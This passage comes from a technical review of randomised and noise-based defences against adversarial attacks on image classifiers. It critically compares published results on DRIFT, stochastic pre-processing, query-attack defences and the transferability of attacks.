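Γ = ( gᵢ·gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖‖gⱼ‖) )²

This measure of alignment is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. The training loss rewards correct labels under every filter and penalises alignment, both between the derivatives of the filters and between the gradients of the logits through filter and classifier together. It also includes adversarial examples built using the classifier without filters.

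On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, 40 steps and five EOT draws per step, Guesmi and Shafique reported:

| Network | Clean | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.66% | 53.78% | 50.12% |
| Inception-v3 | 80.96% | 50.40% | 49.66% |
| DeiT-S | 82.42% | 48.15% | 47.97% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.48% | 56.74% | 54.90% |

JPEG compression scored 0% under the adaptive attacks, and BaRT scored between 0% and 11.23%. Adding BPDA to the attack raised DRIFT's accuracy, which reached 60.19% under PGD on ResNet-v2. DRIFT's filters have exact gradients, and BPDA replaces them with worse ones, so the higher accuracy reflects a weaker attack rather than a stronger defence.

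The evaluation has a more serious weakness in its number of draws. Guesmi and Shafique varied it on ViT-B/16 and found that accuracy was still falling at 20. If the four filters are equally likely, the chance that an attack step includes all of them is easy to calculate:

| Draws per step | Chance of including all four filters | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 57.62% | 37.51% |
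| 10 | 78% | 44.39% | 24.81% |
| 20 | 99% | 38.57% | 18.47% |

Because there are only four filters, an attacker can get the exact average gradient from four gradient computations instead of estimating it by sampling. The main attack used five, so it took more computation and was less accurate than it had to be.

The theory behind DRIFT does not cover this attacker either, because its main theorem concerns perturbations built on a single filter. An attacker who uses all four filters can follow the sum of their gradients. Even if the four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, their sum has a cosine of ½ with each, so a small step along it raises each filter's loss half as much as an equally long step along that filter's own gradient. Training cannot easily make the gradients oppose each other, because its squared-cosine penalty is as large for opposite directions as for identical ones.

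However, reducing the alignment makes a small random sample of gradients noisier. Adding the two alignment penalties raised accuracy on ResNet-v2 under adaptive PGD from 3.70% to 53.78%. Sitawarin and colleagues found that noisier gradients weaken attacks, so some of this gain may come from weakening an attack that uses five draws.

Guesmi and Shafique checked for gradient masking. The gradients neither vanished nor exploded, and they closely matched the measured slope of the loss. The gradients were therefore unlikely to be wrong, but these checks do not show whether 40 steps and five draws were enough.

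The comparisons with other defences are also weak. BaRT fine-tuned its network on transformed images, whereas Guesmi and Shafique applied the transformations only at inference. Their adversarially trained ResNet-v2 had 3.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the leading ImageNet model on RobustBench has 62.12% at the same perturbation budget. DRIFT's highest accuracy under an adaptive AutoAttack was 61.23%, and that attack used BPDA's worse gradients.

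Some of the reported numbers look wrong. With JPEG compression at quality 50, ResNet-v2 was 44.97% accurate on clean images but 65.61% accurate under one oblivious attack, although an attack should not make images easier to classify. The test set also seems to have been small. All of ResNet-v2's JPEG accuracies in the oblivious tests match whole numbers of images out of 189, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven points.

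A fairer test would use a few thousand images, compute all four gradients at every step, and optimize Sitawarin and colleagues' margin loss for at least 1,000 steps.

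## Is it the randomness that helps?

Randomly transforming images lowers a network's accuracy, but retraining the network on transformed images restores most of it. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argued that this retraining also removes the protection the transformations provided. If they are right, any robustness left in a randomised defence must come mostly from something other than the randomness, and a defence without randomness could work as well.

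### Learning to ignore the transformation

Let t be a random transformation and F the classifier that follows it. The classifier is invariant to the transformation if

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every draw of t

A classifier that is invariant to the transformation gives each image the same label with or without it. An attacker can therefore build a perturbation against the classifier F alone and expect it to work on the defended system. The transformation obstructs an attack only by changing the classifier's output, and the same changes cause errors on clean images.

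The condition covers every image, including adversarial ones. Retraining uses ordinary images, so a network could learn to make the same predictions on those with or without the transformation, while its predictions on adversarial images still change. Gao and colleagues suggest that future defences could avoid the trade-off this way. Their argument also covers only the transformation applied at test time. Retraining changes the weights too, and the new weights may be more robust than the old ones, as in noise training.

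They proved the trade-off for a simple case in which each input is a single number x. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and x is Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation 1. The attacker can move x by up to ε. The defence adds a random number θ, which is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The classifier goes through four stages:

1. Without a defence, it takes the sign of x.
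2. With the defence but no retraining, it takes the sign of x + θ. Because θ averages 1, too many inputs come out positive.
3. Retraining moves the threshold to correct for this, which gives the sign of x + θ − 1.
4. A majority vote over many draws of θ cancels the remaining noise and leaves the sign of x again.

Gao and colleagues measured robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. After retraining, this share is

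Φ((1 − ε)/√(1 + σ²)) / Φ(1/√(1 + σ²))

The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* works out the case where ε and σ are both 1. The last column below instead gives robust accuracy in the usual sense, as a share of all inputs:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that stay correct | All inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
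| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The theorem covers the whole path between these stages. As the threshold moves towards its best position, the defended classifier's predictions match the undefended one's more often and its clean accuracy rises, but the share of its correct predictions that stay correct under attack strictly falls.

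The last column supports their point more strongly than their own measure does. The noise never increases the number of inputs that are correct under attack. It only makes the classifier wrong on some inputs before the attack begins, and those inputs then drop out of the comparison. With a smaller budget of ε = 0.5, the noise lowers robust accuracy as a share of all inputs from 69.1% to 60.9%, and retraining brings it back only to 63.8%.

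The example leaves out much of what makes real defences hard to attack. With a single number, the attacker always knows which way to push, so the noise cannot hide the direction. Retraining here only corrects for the average shift of 1, and noise that averaged zero would need no correction. The theorem therefore illustrates the trade-off but does not prove it for deep networks.

### Before and after retraining

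To look for the trade-off in real networks, Gao and colleagues defended a ResNet-34 with 96.9% clean accuracy on Imagenette using up to six of BaRT's transformations. They then fine-tuned it on transformed training images for 30 passes. Before and after fine-tuning, they attacked it with 200 steps of AutoPGD at 8/255, without EOT, and decided each label by majority vote over 500 random draws.

Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Results with Gaussian noise were similar. With σ of 0.3 or more, attacks meant to produce a chosen label almost never worked on the original network but worked far more often after fine-tuning.

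The comparison shows that retraining made this attack easier. It does not show how robust the network was beforehand, because the attack may have had poor gradients to follow when the network was performing poorly on unfamiliar images. Success rates also exclude images that the network already got wrong, which makes an inaccurate network look more robust, as in the one-number example.

This seems to contradict Dziedzic and Krishnan, who found that adding noise at inference was almost useless unless the network had also trained with it. But they increased the noise once the network could tolerate it. Gao and colleagues kept the noise fixed and changed only the training, so their result is that training with noise helps the attacker at a given noise level.

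### Plain PGD is often enough

If randomness were a serious obstacle, an attack that ignored it should fail. Gao and colleagues repeated five published attacks that had used EOT, this time with a single draw per step, and adjusted only settings such as the number and size of the steps:

| Defence | Gradient computations with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradient computations without EOT | Success without EOT |
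|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Detecting attacks by adding noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |
| Keeping only each layer's largest values | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |

The defence that keeps only the largest values makes no random choices. Its outputs jump as the image changes, so the original attack averaged over nearby images to smooth out the jumps.

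Plain PGD works because extra steps can replace extra random draws. For resizing and padding, 200 gradient computations achieved as much as 30,000. The early successes of these defences therefore owed more to short or badly tuned attacks than to unpredictability.

Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over several random draws, becomes useful to the attacker when the noise is large. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks that used Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 in both training and inference, trying to make them output a chosen label. With 1,000 gradient computations per image, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

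### The same noise every time

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of randomness more directly in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They fixed the random seed of three defences, so that every image received the same noise, and attacked both the random and fixed-seed versions with PGD on CIFAR-10.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority label. Smoothing normally uses 100 copies, but with about five or more, a version that reused a fixed set of noise was as robust as one that drew fresh noise each time. As the number of copies grows, both votes approach the vote over all possible noise, so the two versions become nearly the same classifier. Lucas and colleagues attribute the measured robustness to combining predictions around the image. Fixing the noise loses smoothing's provable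 guarantee, which requires random samples.

The next defence adds noise, then adjusts the image in small steps towards one that its network rates as typical. The fixed and random versions were almost equally robust, whether the defence used a single run of this process or combined two or five.

DiffPure, the remaining defence, is a diffusion denoiser like the one that Belousov and colleagues compared with dithering. Fixing the noise that it adds made a difference:

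| Noise patterns in DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, used every time | 67% |
| Two, used alternately | 83% |
| Fresh noise each time | 88% |

The defence did as well with three rotating noise patterns as with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, since one fixed pattern kept 67 of the 88 points.

The jump from one pattern to two also casts doubt on the other 21 points. Two known patterns add little unpredictability, and an attacker could average the gradient over both with twice the computation per step. If alternating between them added 16 points, the attack was probably following a gradient that changed at every step, and the same weakness may have raised the figure for fresh noise. Gao and colleagues warned that DiffPure's robustness is hard to establish because the method is complex and needs a lot of computation.

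Fixed noise also makes a defence easier to test. Lucas and colleagues proposed a check that picks one to six directions around an image, tries a grid of points along them, and compares the result with PGD restricted to the same directions. On an undefended network, PGD with 20 restarts found an adversarial example for every image known to have one. On the network that keeps only each layer's largest values, PGD found one for 91% of such images and the grid for 95%, which suggests that the gradients were misleading. The grid results would be much harder to interpret if fresh noise changed the network's output at each point from one query to the next.

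### Trying again

Randomness creates a weakness that a deterministic classifier does not have, because an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and wait for a mistake. If the classifier labels an image correctly with probability p on each independent try, it is right on all N tries with probability

pᴺ

If a randomised classifier has a 99% chance of labelling an image correctly on each independent try, its chance of being right on all 100 tries is about 37%. A deterministic classifier that is right on 99% of images is still right on the same 99% after any number of tries.

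Lucas and colleagues call this the "nag factor". They measured it by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into votes. Randomised smoothing became less accurate as the number of tries rose, and it ended up less accurate than the fixed-seed version at every vote size they tested, including 100. The images contained no adversarial perturbation, so the attacker needed no gradients or skill.

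Voting helps when a clear majority of an image's noisy copies get the right label, but much less when the majority is narrow. Suppose there are two classes and each vote uses 101 copies. If 70% of noisy copies get the right label, the vote almost never fails. If 60% do, it fails about 2% of the time, and an attacker with 100 tries has an almost 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

This is a serious problem for a filter that lets people upload a rejected picture again without penalty, but a minor one where each failed attempt risks exposing the attacker. A defender could compute the noise from the image itself so that an exact copy always gets the same answer, but an attacker could then get new noise by changing one pixel by one grey level.

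### Noise against query attacks

The best case for randomness is as a defence against attackers who lack the model's weights. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary of their paper, Gao and colleagues wrote that they found no evidence that random pre-processing works against white-box attacks, but accepted that it hinders attackers who can send only a few queries.

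To estimate the slope of a class score s in a direction u, a query attack compares two answers:

( s(x + μu) − s(x) ) / μ

The step μ is small, so the answers differ only slightly, and a little noise can hide the difference. Suppose the step changes the score by 0.001, while random noise changes each answer by about 0.01. The measured difference then has the right sign only 53% of the time. To raise this to 84%, the attacker has to repeat each query about 200 times, so testing one direction takes about 400 queries instead of two.

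Adding small Gaussian noise to the input is the simplest such defence. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compares it with the paper's own method, which multiplies all the logits by one random positive number, drawn anew for each query. This scaling changes the scores but never the predicted label, so clean accuracy stays the same. On the paper's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, input noise of σ = 0.01 lowered clean accuracy by 0.78 points, and σ = 0.02 lowered it by 3.44 points.

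They attacked the ResNet-18 with Square Attack at an L∞ budget of 0.05, about 13 grey levels, repeating each query and averaging the answers. The table gives the attack's success rate:

| Repeats per query | Input noise, σ = 0.01 | Input noise, σ = 0.02 | Scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | Scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.76% | 57.01% | 40.48% | 36.34% |
| 5 | 77.36% | 67.19% | 50.50% | 41.22% |
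| 10 | 82.70% | 74.17% | 55.48% | 42.53% |
| 25 | 96.97% | 94.94% | 62.45% | 75.73% |
| 100 | 83.69% | 84.92% | 74.07% | 73.24% |

Dashtbani and colleagues put the attack's success rate against input noise at almost 80% for five and ten repeats. With 25 repeats, the attack nearly always succeeded. The rates were lower at 100 repeats, probably because the limit of 10,000 queries leaves only 100 steps.

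Averaging may not have been necessary against the weaker noise (σ = 0.01). Ten repeats over 1,000 steps use 10,000 queries, and elsewhere in the paper the ordinary attack succeeded between 86% and 90% of the time with that many. The paper gives two different figures for 1,000 queries without averaging, 56.76% in one table and 76.10% in another, so the benefit of averaging is uncertain. Either way, input noise mainly delays Square Attack, which always succeeded against the undefended network and needed about 115 queries on average.

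Random scaling held up better, but averaging is a poor way to attack it. The same m multiplies every logit, so it cancels in a ratio such as

(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three largest logits. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the label is about to change. The defended system in the paper returns the scaled logits, so an attacker could compute the ratio from a single query and lower it step by step. Dashtbani and colleagues did not report such an attack.

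### Deterministic ways to mislead a query attack

Averaging removes random errors but leaves a constant bias in place. Several defences therefore return deliberately misleading scores that are the same every time.

An early example, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), adjusts the scores so that the attacker's loss appears to rise over certain ranges where it actually falls. The pattern is predictable, and two teams got around it the same way, by reversing the direction of the search whenever progress stalls. With this change, Dashtbani and colleagues raised the success rate of Square Attack against AAA from 45.80% to 81.42%.

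Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), the other team, proposed a replacement in *Dashed Line Defense*. Their defence divides the margin between the two highest scores into intervals. Within each interval, the reported margin jumps between a line that rises with the true margin and one that falls. An attacker who sees the reported value cannot tell which line it came from, so neither lowering nor raising it is a reliable strategy.

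Fu and colleagues built one version that picks the line at random and another that picks it by a fixed rule, which makes their experiment a clean comparison of randomness with determinism. They ran Square Attack with 2,500 queries on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the ordinary search and three variants designed to escape such traps. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the four:

| Defence | WideResNet | RegNet | MaxViT |
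|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, σ = 0.02 | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| AAA, wave-shaped version | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| Dashed line, random | 61.3% | 66.6% | 82.2% |
| Dashed line, fixed rule | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

The random and fixed versions differ by less than one point on every network. Fu and colleagues think the random version is easier to bypass, but they use it mainly because it simplifies their proofs.

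The absolute figures are less reliable because the attack is generally weak. The variant that worked best against the dashed line, which sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a local optimum, left even an undefended WideResNet with 58.1% accuracy. A better attack would probably lower the 60.9% considerably.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) describe a more calculated defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. For each query, their system computes the direction that would lower the margin, then chooses scores that point the attacker elsewhere. It keeps the top label, limits the total change in the scores to 0.5, and adds about 15% to the computing time. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack with 1,000 queries succeeded on 30.71% of images against this defence, compared with 47.31% against random scaling and 80.52% against input noise.

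On ImageNet with a vision transformer, they also tried repeated queries and the reversing search. The better of the two succeeded 30.12% of the time, compared with 33.83% for ordinary Square Attack. Neither was a real adaptive attack on this defence, because repeating a query to a deterministic system only wastes queries and the reversing search was designed for AAA. The defence also misdirects the attacker only partly. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction exposed to the attacker was on average 25° to 28° from the true one, and a small step 28° off course still makes 88% of the intended progress.

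These defences change the scores but not the label, so they do nothing against the Boundary Attack and other attacks that use only labels. A service that doesn't need to publish scores could block score-based attacks more simply by returning only the label. Input noise can also disturb label-only attacks, because it sometimes changes the label.

### When theory favours a random choice

There is also a theoretical argument for randomness. *Randomization Matters* (Pinot et al., 2020) treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game and shows that no pair of deterministic strategies is stable, because one side can always do better by switching. Under mild conditions on the data, it also proves that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one has a lower error rate under attack.

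Suppose that, for a certain image, one perturbation within the attacker's budget fools network A and another fools network B, but none fools both. If the defender always uses the same network, an attacker who knows which one can always fool it on that image. If the defender instead picks one of the two at random for each query, any single perturbation succeeds at most half the time.

The result depends on what the attacker can do. Pinot and colleagues' attacker knows both networks and the probability of each, but has to choose a perturbation before a network is drawn, is penalised for altering images, and gets only one attempt. With ten attempts against the random pair, the chance of at least one success rises from 50% to 99.9%.

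A random choice is not always the best way to combine networks, either. With three networks, if each perturbation could fool at most one, choosing at random would fail up to a third of the time, while a majority vote would never fail. Both examples assume that a perturbation made for one network does not fool the others, but adversarial examples often do fool other networks.

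## Do noise and dithering reduce the transfer of attacks between models?

Noise or dithering could protect a target model against attacks built on a different source model, either by making the target less sensitive to small changes in general or by making it sensitive to different changes from those that fool the source. But attackers can also use noise while building a perturbation, which makes it transfer more often.

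### Measuring transfer

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples built on the source that the target mislabels. For N examples x′ᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and a target f, it is

(1/N) Σᵢ 1[ f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ ]

where 1[ ] equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use this formula in a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks.

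The formula also counts images that the target would have mislabelled without an attack. This makes little difference if the target is 95% accurate on clean images, but ordinary errors can make up most of the rate if a defence has lowered clean accuracy. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem in its ImageNet experiments by using only photographs that every network labelled correctly. Another solution is to count an attack as successful only if it produces a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, since a network rarely gives that label by accident. These targeted attacks transfer much less often.

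### Gradient size and alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple formula for the effect of a transfer attack. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, and ĝ the same gradient for the source. With an L2 budget of ε, the attacker moves the image a distance ε along ĝ. If ε is small, the target's loss rises by about

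ε (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would follow g itself and raise the loss by ε‖g‖. The gradient alignment, cos θ, is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that carries over.

For an L∞ budget, the rise is ε Σᵢ sign(ĝᵢ)gᵢ, so it depends on how often the signs of the two gradients match. If all entries of g are equally large and 60% of the signs match, the transfer attack produces 20% of the white-box rise.

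Separately trained networks share some directions. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, measured an average alignment of 0.21 between pairs of small networks trained on MNIST digits. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels typically have an alignment of about 0.04.

A simplified example shows how noise might change this. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of two perpendicular parts. The shared part has length 1 and is the same in both networks. The private part has length 2 and is perpendicular to the other network's gradient. Each gradient then has length √5, or about 2.24, and the alignment is 1/5, close to the measured value. Suppose also that smoothing a network, for example by noise training, removes the private part and leaves the shared part unchanged:

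| Source | Target | Alignment | Rise under white-box attack | Rise under transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.20 | 2.24ε | 0.45ε |
| Ordinary | Smoothed | 0.45 | 1.00ε | 0.45ε |
| Smoothed | Ordinary | 0.45 | 2.24ε | 1.00ε |
| Smoothed | Smoothed | 1.00 | 1.00ε | 1.00ε |

Smoothing the target more than halves the effect of a white-box attack but doesn't weaken a transfer attack, which doesn't use the part of the gradient unique to the target. Smoothing the source more than doubles the effect of the transfer attack. Actual training with noise should reduce transfer somewhat, because Bishop's penalty applies to the whole gradient and so would probably also shrink the part the models share.

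An experiment by Adam and colleagues fits this picture. They trained pairs of digit networks with a penalty that controlled the length of the gradient. One network in each pair had a gradient length of 0.1, and the other had a longer gradient. They then attacked each network with examples built on the other, using many small gradient-sign steps and a deliberately large budget:

| Gradient length of the steeper network | Transfer from smooth to steep | Transfer from steep to smooth |
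|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| 1.0 | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| 3.0 | 78.3% | 27.8% |
| 5.0 | 75.7% | 17.6% |
| 7.0 | 76.8% | 14.3% |

Adam and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the difference in gradient size. However, the target in the last column always has a gradient length of 0.1, so its own gradient cannot explain the fall from 82.3% to 14.3%. The steeper sources must have produced worse attack directions. A smooth target can therefore seem safe against attacks built on ordinary networks and still be vulnerable to attacks built on another smooth network.

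Demontis and colleagues similarly found that simpler or more strongly regularised models usually make better source models, because their loss changes less when they are trained on a different sample of the data. An irregular loss surface can lead an attack to a local maximum that exists only in the source. They also warned against comparing gradient sizes between different kinds of model, since a larger gradient in one kind doesn't necessarily mean it is more vulnerable.

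### Targets trained with randomness

*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) describes Random Spiking, a method designed partly to reduce transfer. The defence adds a filter after the network's first convolutional layer. The filter replaces a random minority of the layer's values with noise, drawn uniformly between the smallest and largest values in the current batch. Training does not pass gradients back through the replaced values. In the main tests, the noise stayed on and the classifier averaged its scores over ten runs, so the results combine the effects of noise during training and testing.

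Ge and colleagues also proposed a stronger way to test transfer. Their attacker knows the network's design, the defence, the training method and the kind of data used, but not the final weights. Such an attacker can train copies of the target. The usual test builds an attack on one copy and tries it on another. Ge and colleagues argue that a determined attacker would do more:

1. Train 16 networks with the same defence, each on a random half of the training data.
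2. Build each adversarial example to fool eight of them at once, by adding up their losses.
3. Set aside one of the other eight as the target, and try the example on the remaining seven.
4. Use the example against the target only if it fools at least five of those seven.

This procedure handles randomness in training much as EOT handles randomness in use. It produced examples that transferred significantly more often than those built on a single copy, even when the perturbations were small. Many earlier transfer tests used only one source and may therefore have overstated how well a defence works.

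Under the stronger attack, Random Spiking combined with adversarial training resisted transfer best across MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and did significantly better than adversarial training with dropout. The results appear only as shades of grey on a chart, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

The perturbation lengths are more informative. Ge and colleagues measured these average L2 lengths on CIFAR-10 with a targeted C&W attack:

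| Training | To fool one network | To fool eight at once | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Dropout | 0.17 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| Random Spiking | 0.32 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| Dropout with adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1.6 |
| Random Spiking with adversarial training | 0.39 | 0.64 | 1.6 |

One aim of Random Spiking was to make separately trained networks differ more, so that an attack on one would not work on another. If that had worked, fooling eight networks at once should have become much harder relative to fooling one. On CIFAR-10 the ratio of the two difficulties hardly changed, so most of the gain seems to come from each network being harder to fool. On MNIST the ratio rose from about 1.2 to 1.3, but Random Spiking alone did not make an individual network harder to fool.

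The gain is also small in absolute terms. Even 0.39 is below the standard L2 budget of 0.5, and producing a chosen label is harder than causing just any mistake. The defence raised the error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images from 4.4% to 5.6%, or to 6.2% with adversarial training.

### Keeping some networks secret

Another approach is to train many networks and let the attacker see only one. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, trained pools of 10, 20 or 50 networks from different random starting weights. The attacker receives the full weights of one randomly chosen network. For each image, the defender either picks a network at random from the same pool or takes a majority vote of all of them. In a version that requires less computation, the defender has one network and adds a little Gaussian noise to its weights, with standard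 deviation 0.01.

These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack that tried to produce a chosen label. The networks were about 84% accurate on clean images:

| Classifier | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked network itself | 74.5% | 43.5% | 15.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 78.7% | 54.4% | 22.5% |
| Random network from a pool of ten | 82.5% | 71.7% | 58.1% |
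| Majority vote of the ten | 87.6% | 84.8% | 66.5% |
| Attacked network with noise on its weights | 77.7% | 77.5% | 58.6% |

The attack was weak for its budget of 0.03, or about eight grey levels, at which stronger attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost 0%. A perturbation that often fails to fool the network it was made for is a poor test of transfer. Zhou and colleagues also ran C&W attacks, which reduced the attacked network's accuracy to nearly 0%, but the pools still kept much of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Attacks transferred more often between networks trained on German traffic signs.

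A majority vote of the pool did better than choosing one network at random at every budget. A defender who picks one of ten networks at random has a 10% chance of picking the one that the attacker has, whereas in a vote the other nine can outvote it.

Both versions depend on the attacker not having the other nine networks. These networks act as a secret key, but the attacker can approximate them by training similar ones, as in the test that Ge and colleagues proposed. Zhou and colleagues did not report such an attack.

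Noise on the weights lowered clean accuracy only from 84.0% to 83.3%. Against a C&W attack that stops as soon as the label changes, the noise raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 69.7 percentage points. But when the targeted attack pushed images farther past the decision boundary, the noisy network did no better than the original. Dziedzic and Krishnan found the same weakness in noise added to the image after training.

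### Targets trained on rounded or dithered images

Neither Random Spiking nor the pools test a network that trains on noisy images and then runs without noise. The closest experiment for rounding is by Miyazato and colleagues. In it, training on rounded images helped against a transferred attack, but less than adversarial training did.

The main evidence on dithering comes from applying it when the network is in use. The oblivious attacks of Belousov and colleagues were in effect transfer attacks from the undefended network to the same network with dithering in front. They did not test dithering used only in training. Testing that would require attacking the trained network with examples built on a second network trained the same way, as well as examples built on an ordinary network.

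Dithering should disrupt some perturbations more than others, because a target given dithered images has to rely mainly on local averages. Perturbations from an ordinary source often vary from pixel to pixel, so much of their effect cancels within each small area and the alignment in the formula is low. An attacker can raise the alignment by making the perturbation smoother.

### Averaging over noise to improve the source

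Wu and colleagues did this by averaging the source's gradient over noisy copies of the image:

ḡ = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x′ + ξᵢ), where each ξᵢ is fresh Gaussian noise

Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image is the same calculation as EOT for a classifier that adds noise, but here neither the source nor the target model needs to add any. The averaging is meant to remove irregularities in the gradient that are specific to the source. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the averaged gradient was better aligned with the target's gradient than the original was, and that using more copies improved the alignment.

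On ImageNet they compared 100 ordinary steps with five steps that each averaged over 20 copies, so both attacks needed 100 gradient computations. The noise had a standard deviation of 15 grey levels, and the L∞ budget was also 15 levels:

| Source | Target | Ordinary gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | 52.5% | 81.3% |
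| VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 16.7% | 41.6% |
| VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

The gain was largest between different designs. VGG-13 and VGG-19 are so similar that an ordinary attack already transferred over 90% of the time.

Averaging does little to help a poor source model. On CIFAR-10, 30.8% of multi-step attacks from a LeNet with only 76.9% clean accuracy transferred to a ResNet-20 without averaging, and 31.7% transferred with it. Each source also has a best noise level. Too little noise leaves the irregularities in place, while with too much, the gradient comes from a loss so blurred that it no longer describes the image well.

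The averaged attacks also survived rotation, blur, JPEG compression and added noise better than ordinary ones, although Wu and colleagues had built them to withstand only noise. They did not test dithering, but the averaged attacks would probably survive it better too, because dithering, like blur and noise, mainly changes fine detail.

### Slightly robust sources

Instead of averaging gradients during the attack, an attacker can start with a smoother network. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, built targeted attacks on ResNet-50 networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training. The attacks had an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ran for 300 steps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The columns below show the L2 budget used to train the source, and the figures give the share of images that received the attacker's chosen label:

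| Target | Ordinary source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

An L2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by less than a tenth of a grey level. Yet training at that budget nearly doubled the success rate against VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold against ViT.

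Success against convolutional targets peaked when the source network's training budget was about 0.1, then fell as the source became more robust. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the features that ordinary networks rely on, so attacks built on them do not change those features. Attacks built on ordinary networks almost never transferred to adversarially trained targets, but success against these targets rose substantially as the source became more robust. This agrees with the digit experiments, in which smooth targets were vulnerable mainly to attacks built on smooth sources.

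Noise training might also produce a good source network. By the half-space relation, an image is 0.1 from the nearest error if 16% of its noisy copies are misclassified at σ = 0.1. Noise training does not have to be very effective to bring the error rate below 16%, so it could provide the slight robustness that helped most in these experiments. If so, a defender who publishes a noise-trained network may be helping attackers fool other people's networks. Springer and colleagues used only adversarially trained sources, so this is a conjecture.

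### Transforming the image while building the attack

Attacks can also vary the image between gradient computations without adding noise. The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, an operation Xie and colleagues had earlier proposed as a defence. In an attack, it discourages perturbations that work only at one exact size and position, which often depend on details of the source model.

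Later methods used more varied transformations. Some shift the image, change its brightness or mix in a little of another picture. The Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which Belousov and colleagues used against dithering, gets more variety by transforming blocks of the image separately, while leaving the overall layout recognisable. Random transformations make the gradient noisier, so these attacks usually average it over several transformed copies. OPS, the strongest attack of this type in the 2026 benchmark, combines transformations with random perturbations of the image.

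Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, using a ResNet-50 as the source model. Each attack ran for ten steps with an L∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget on RobustBench. The last three targets have defences. "AT" is an adversarially trained network, "RS" is apparently randomised smoothing, and DiffPure is the diffusion denoiser.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | AT | RS | DiffPure |
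|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 26.2% | 8.7% |
| With momentum (MI-FGSM) | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 27.4% | 13.3% |
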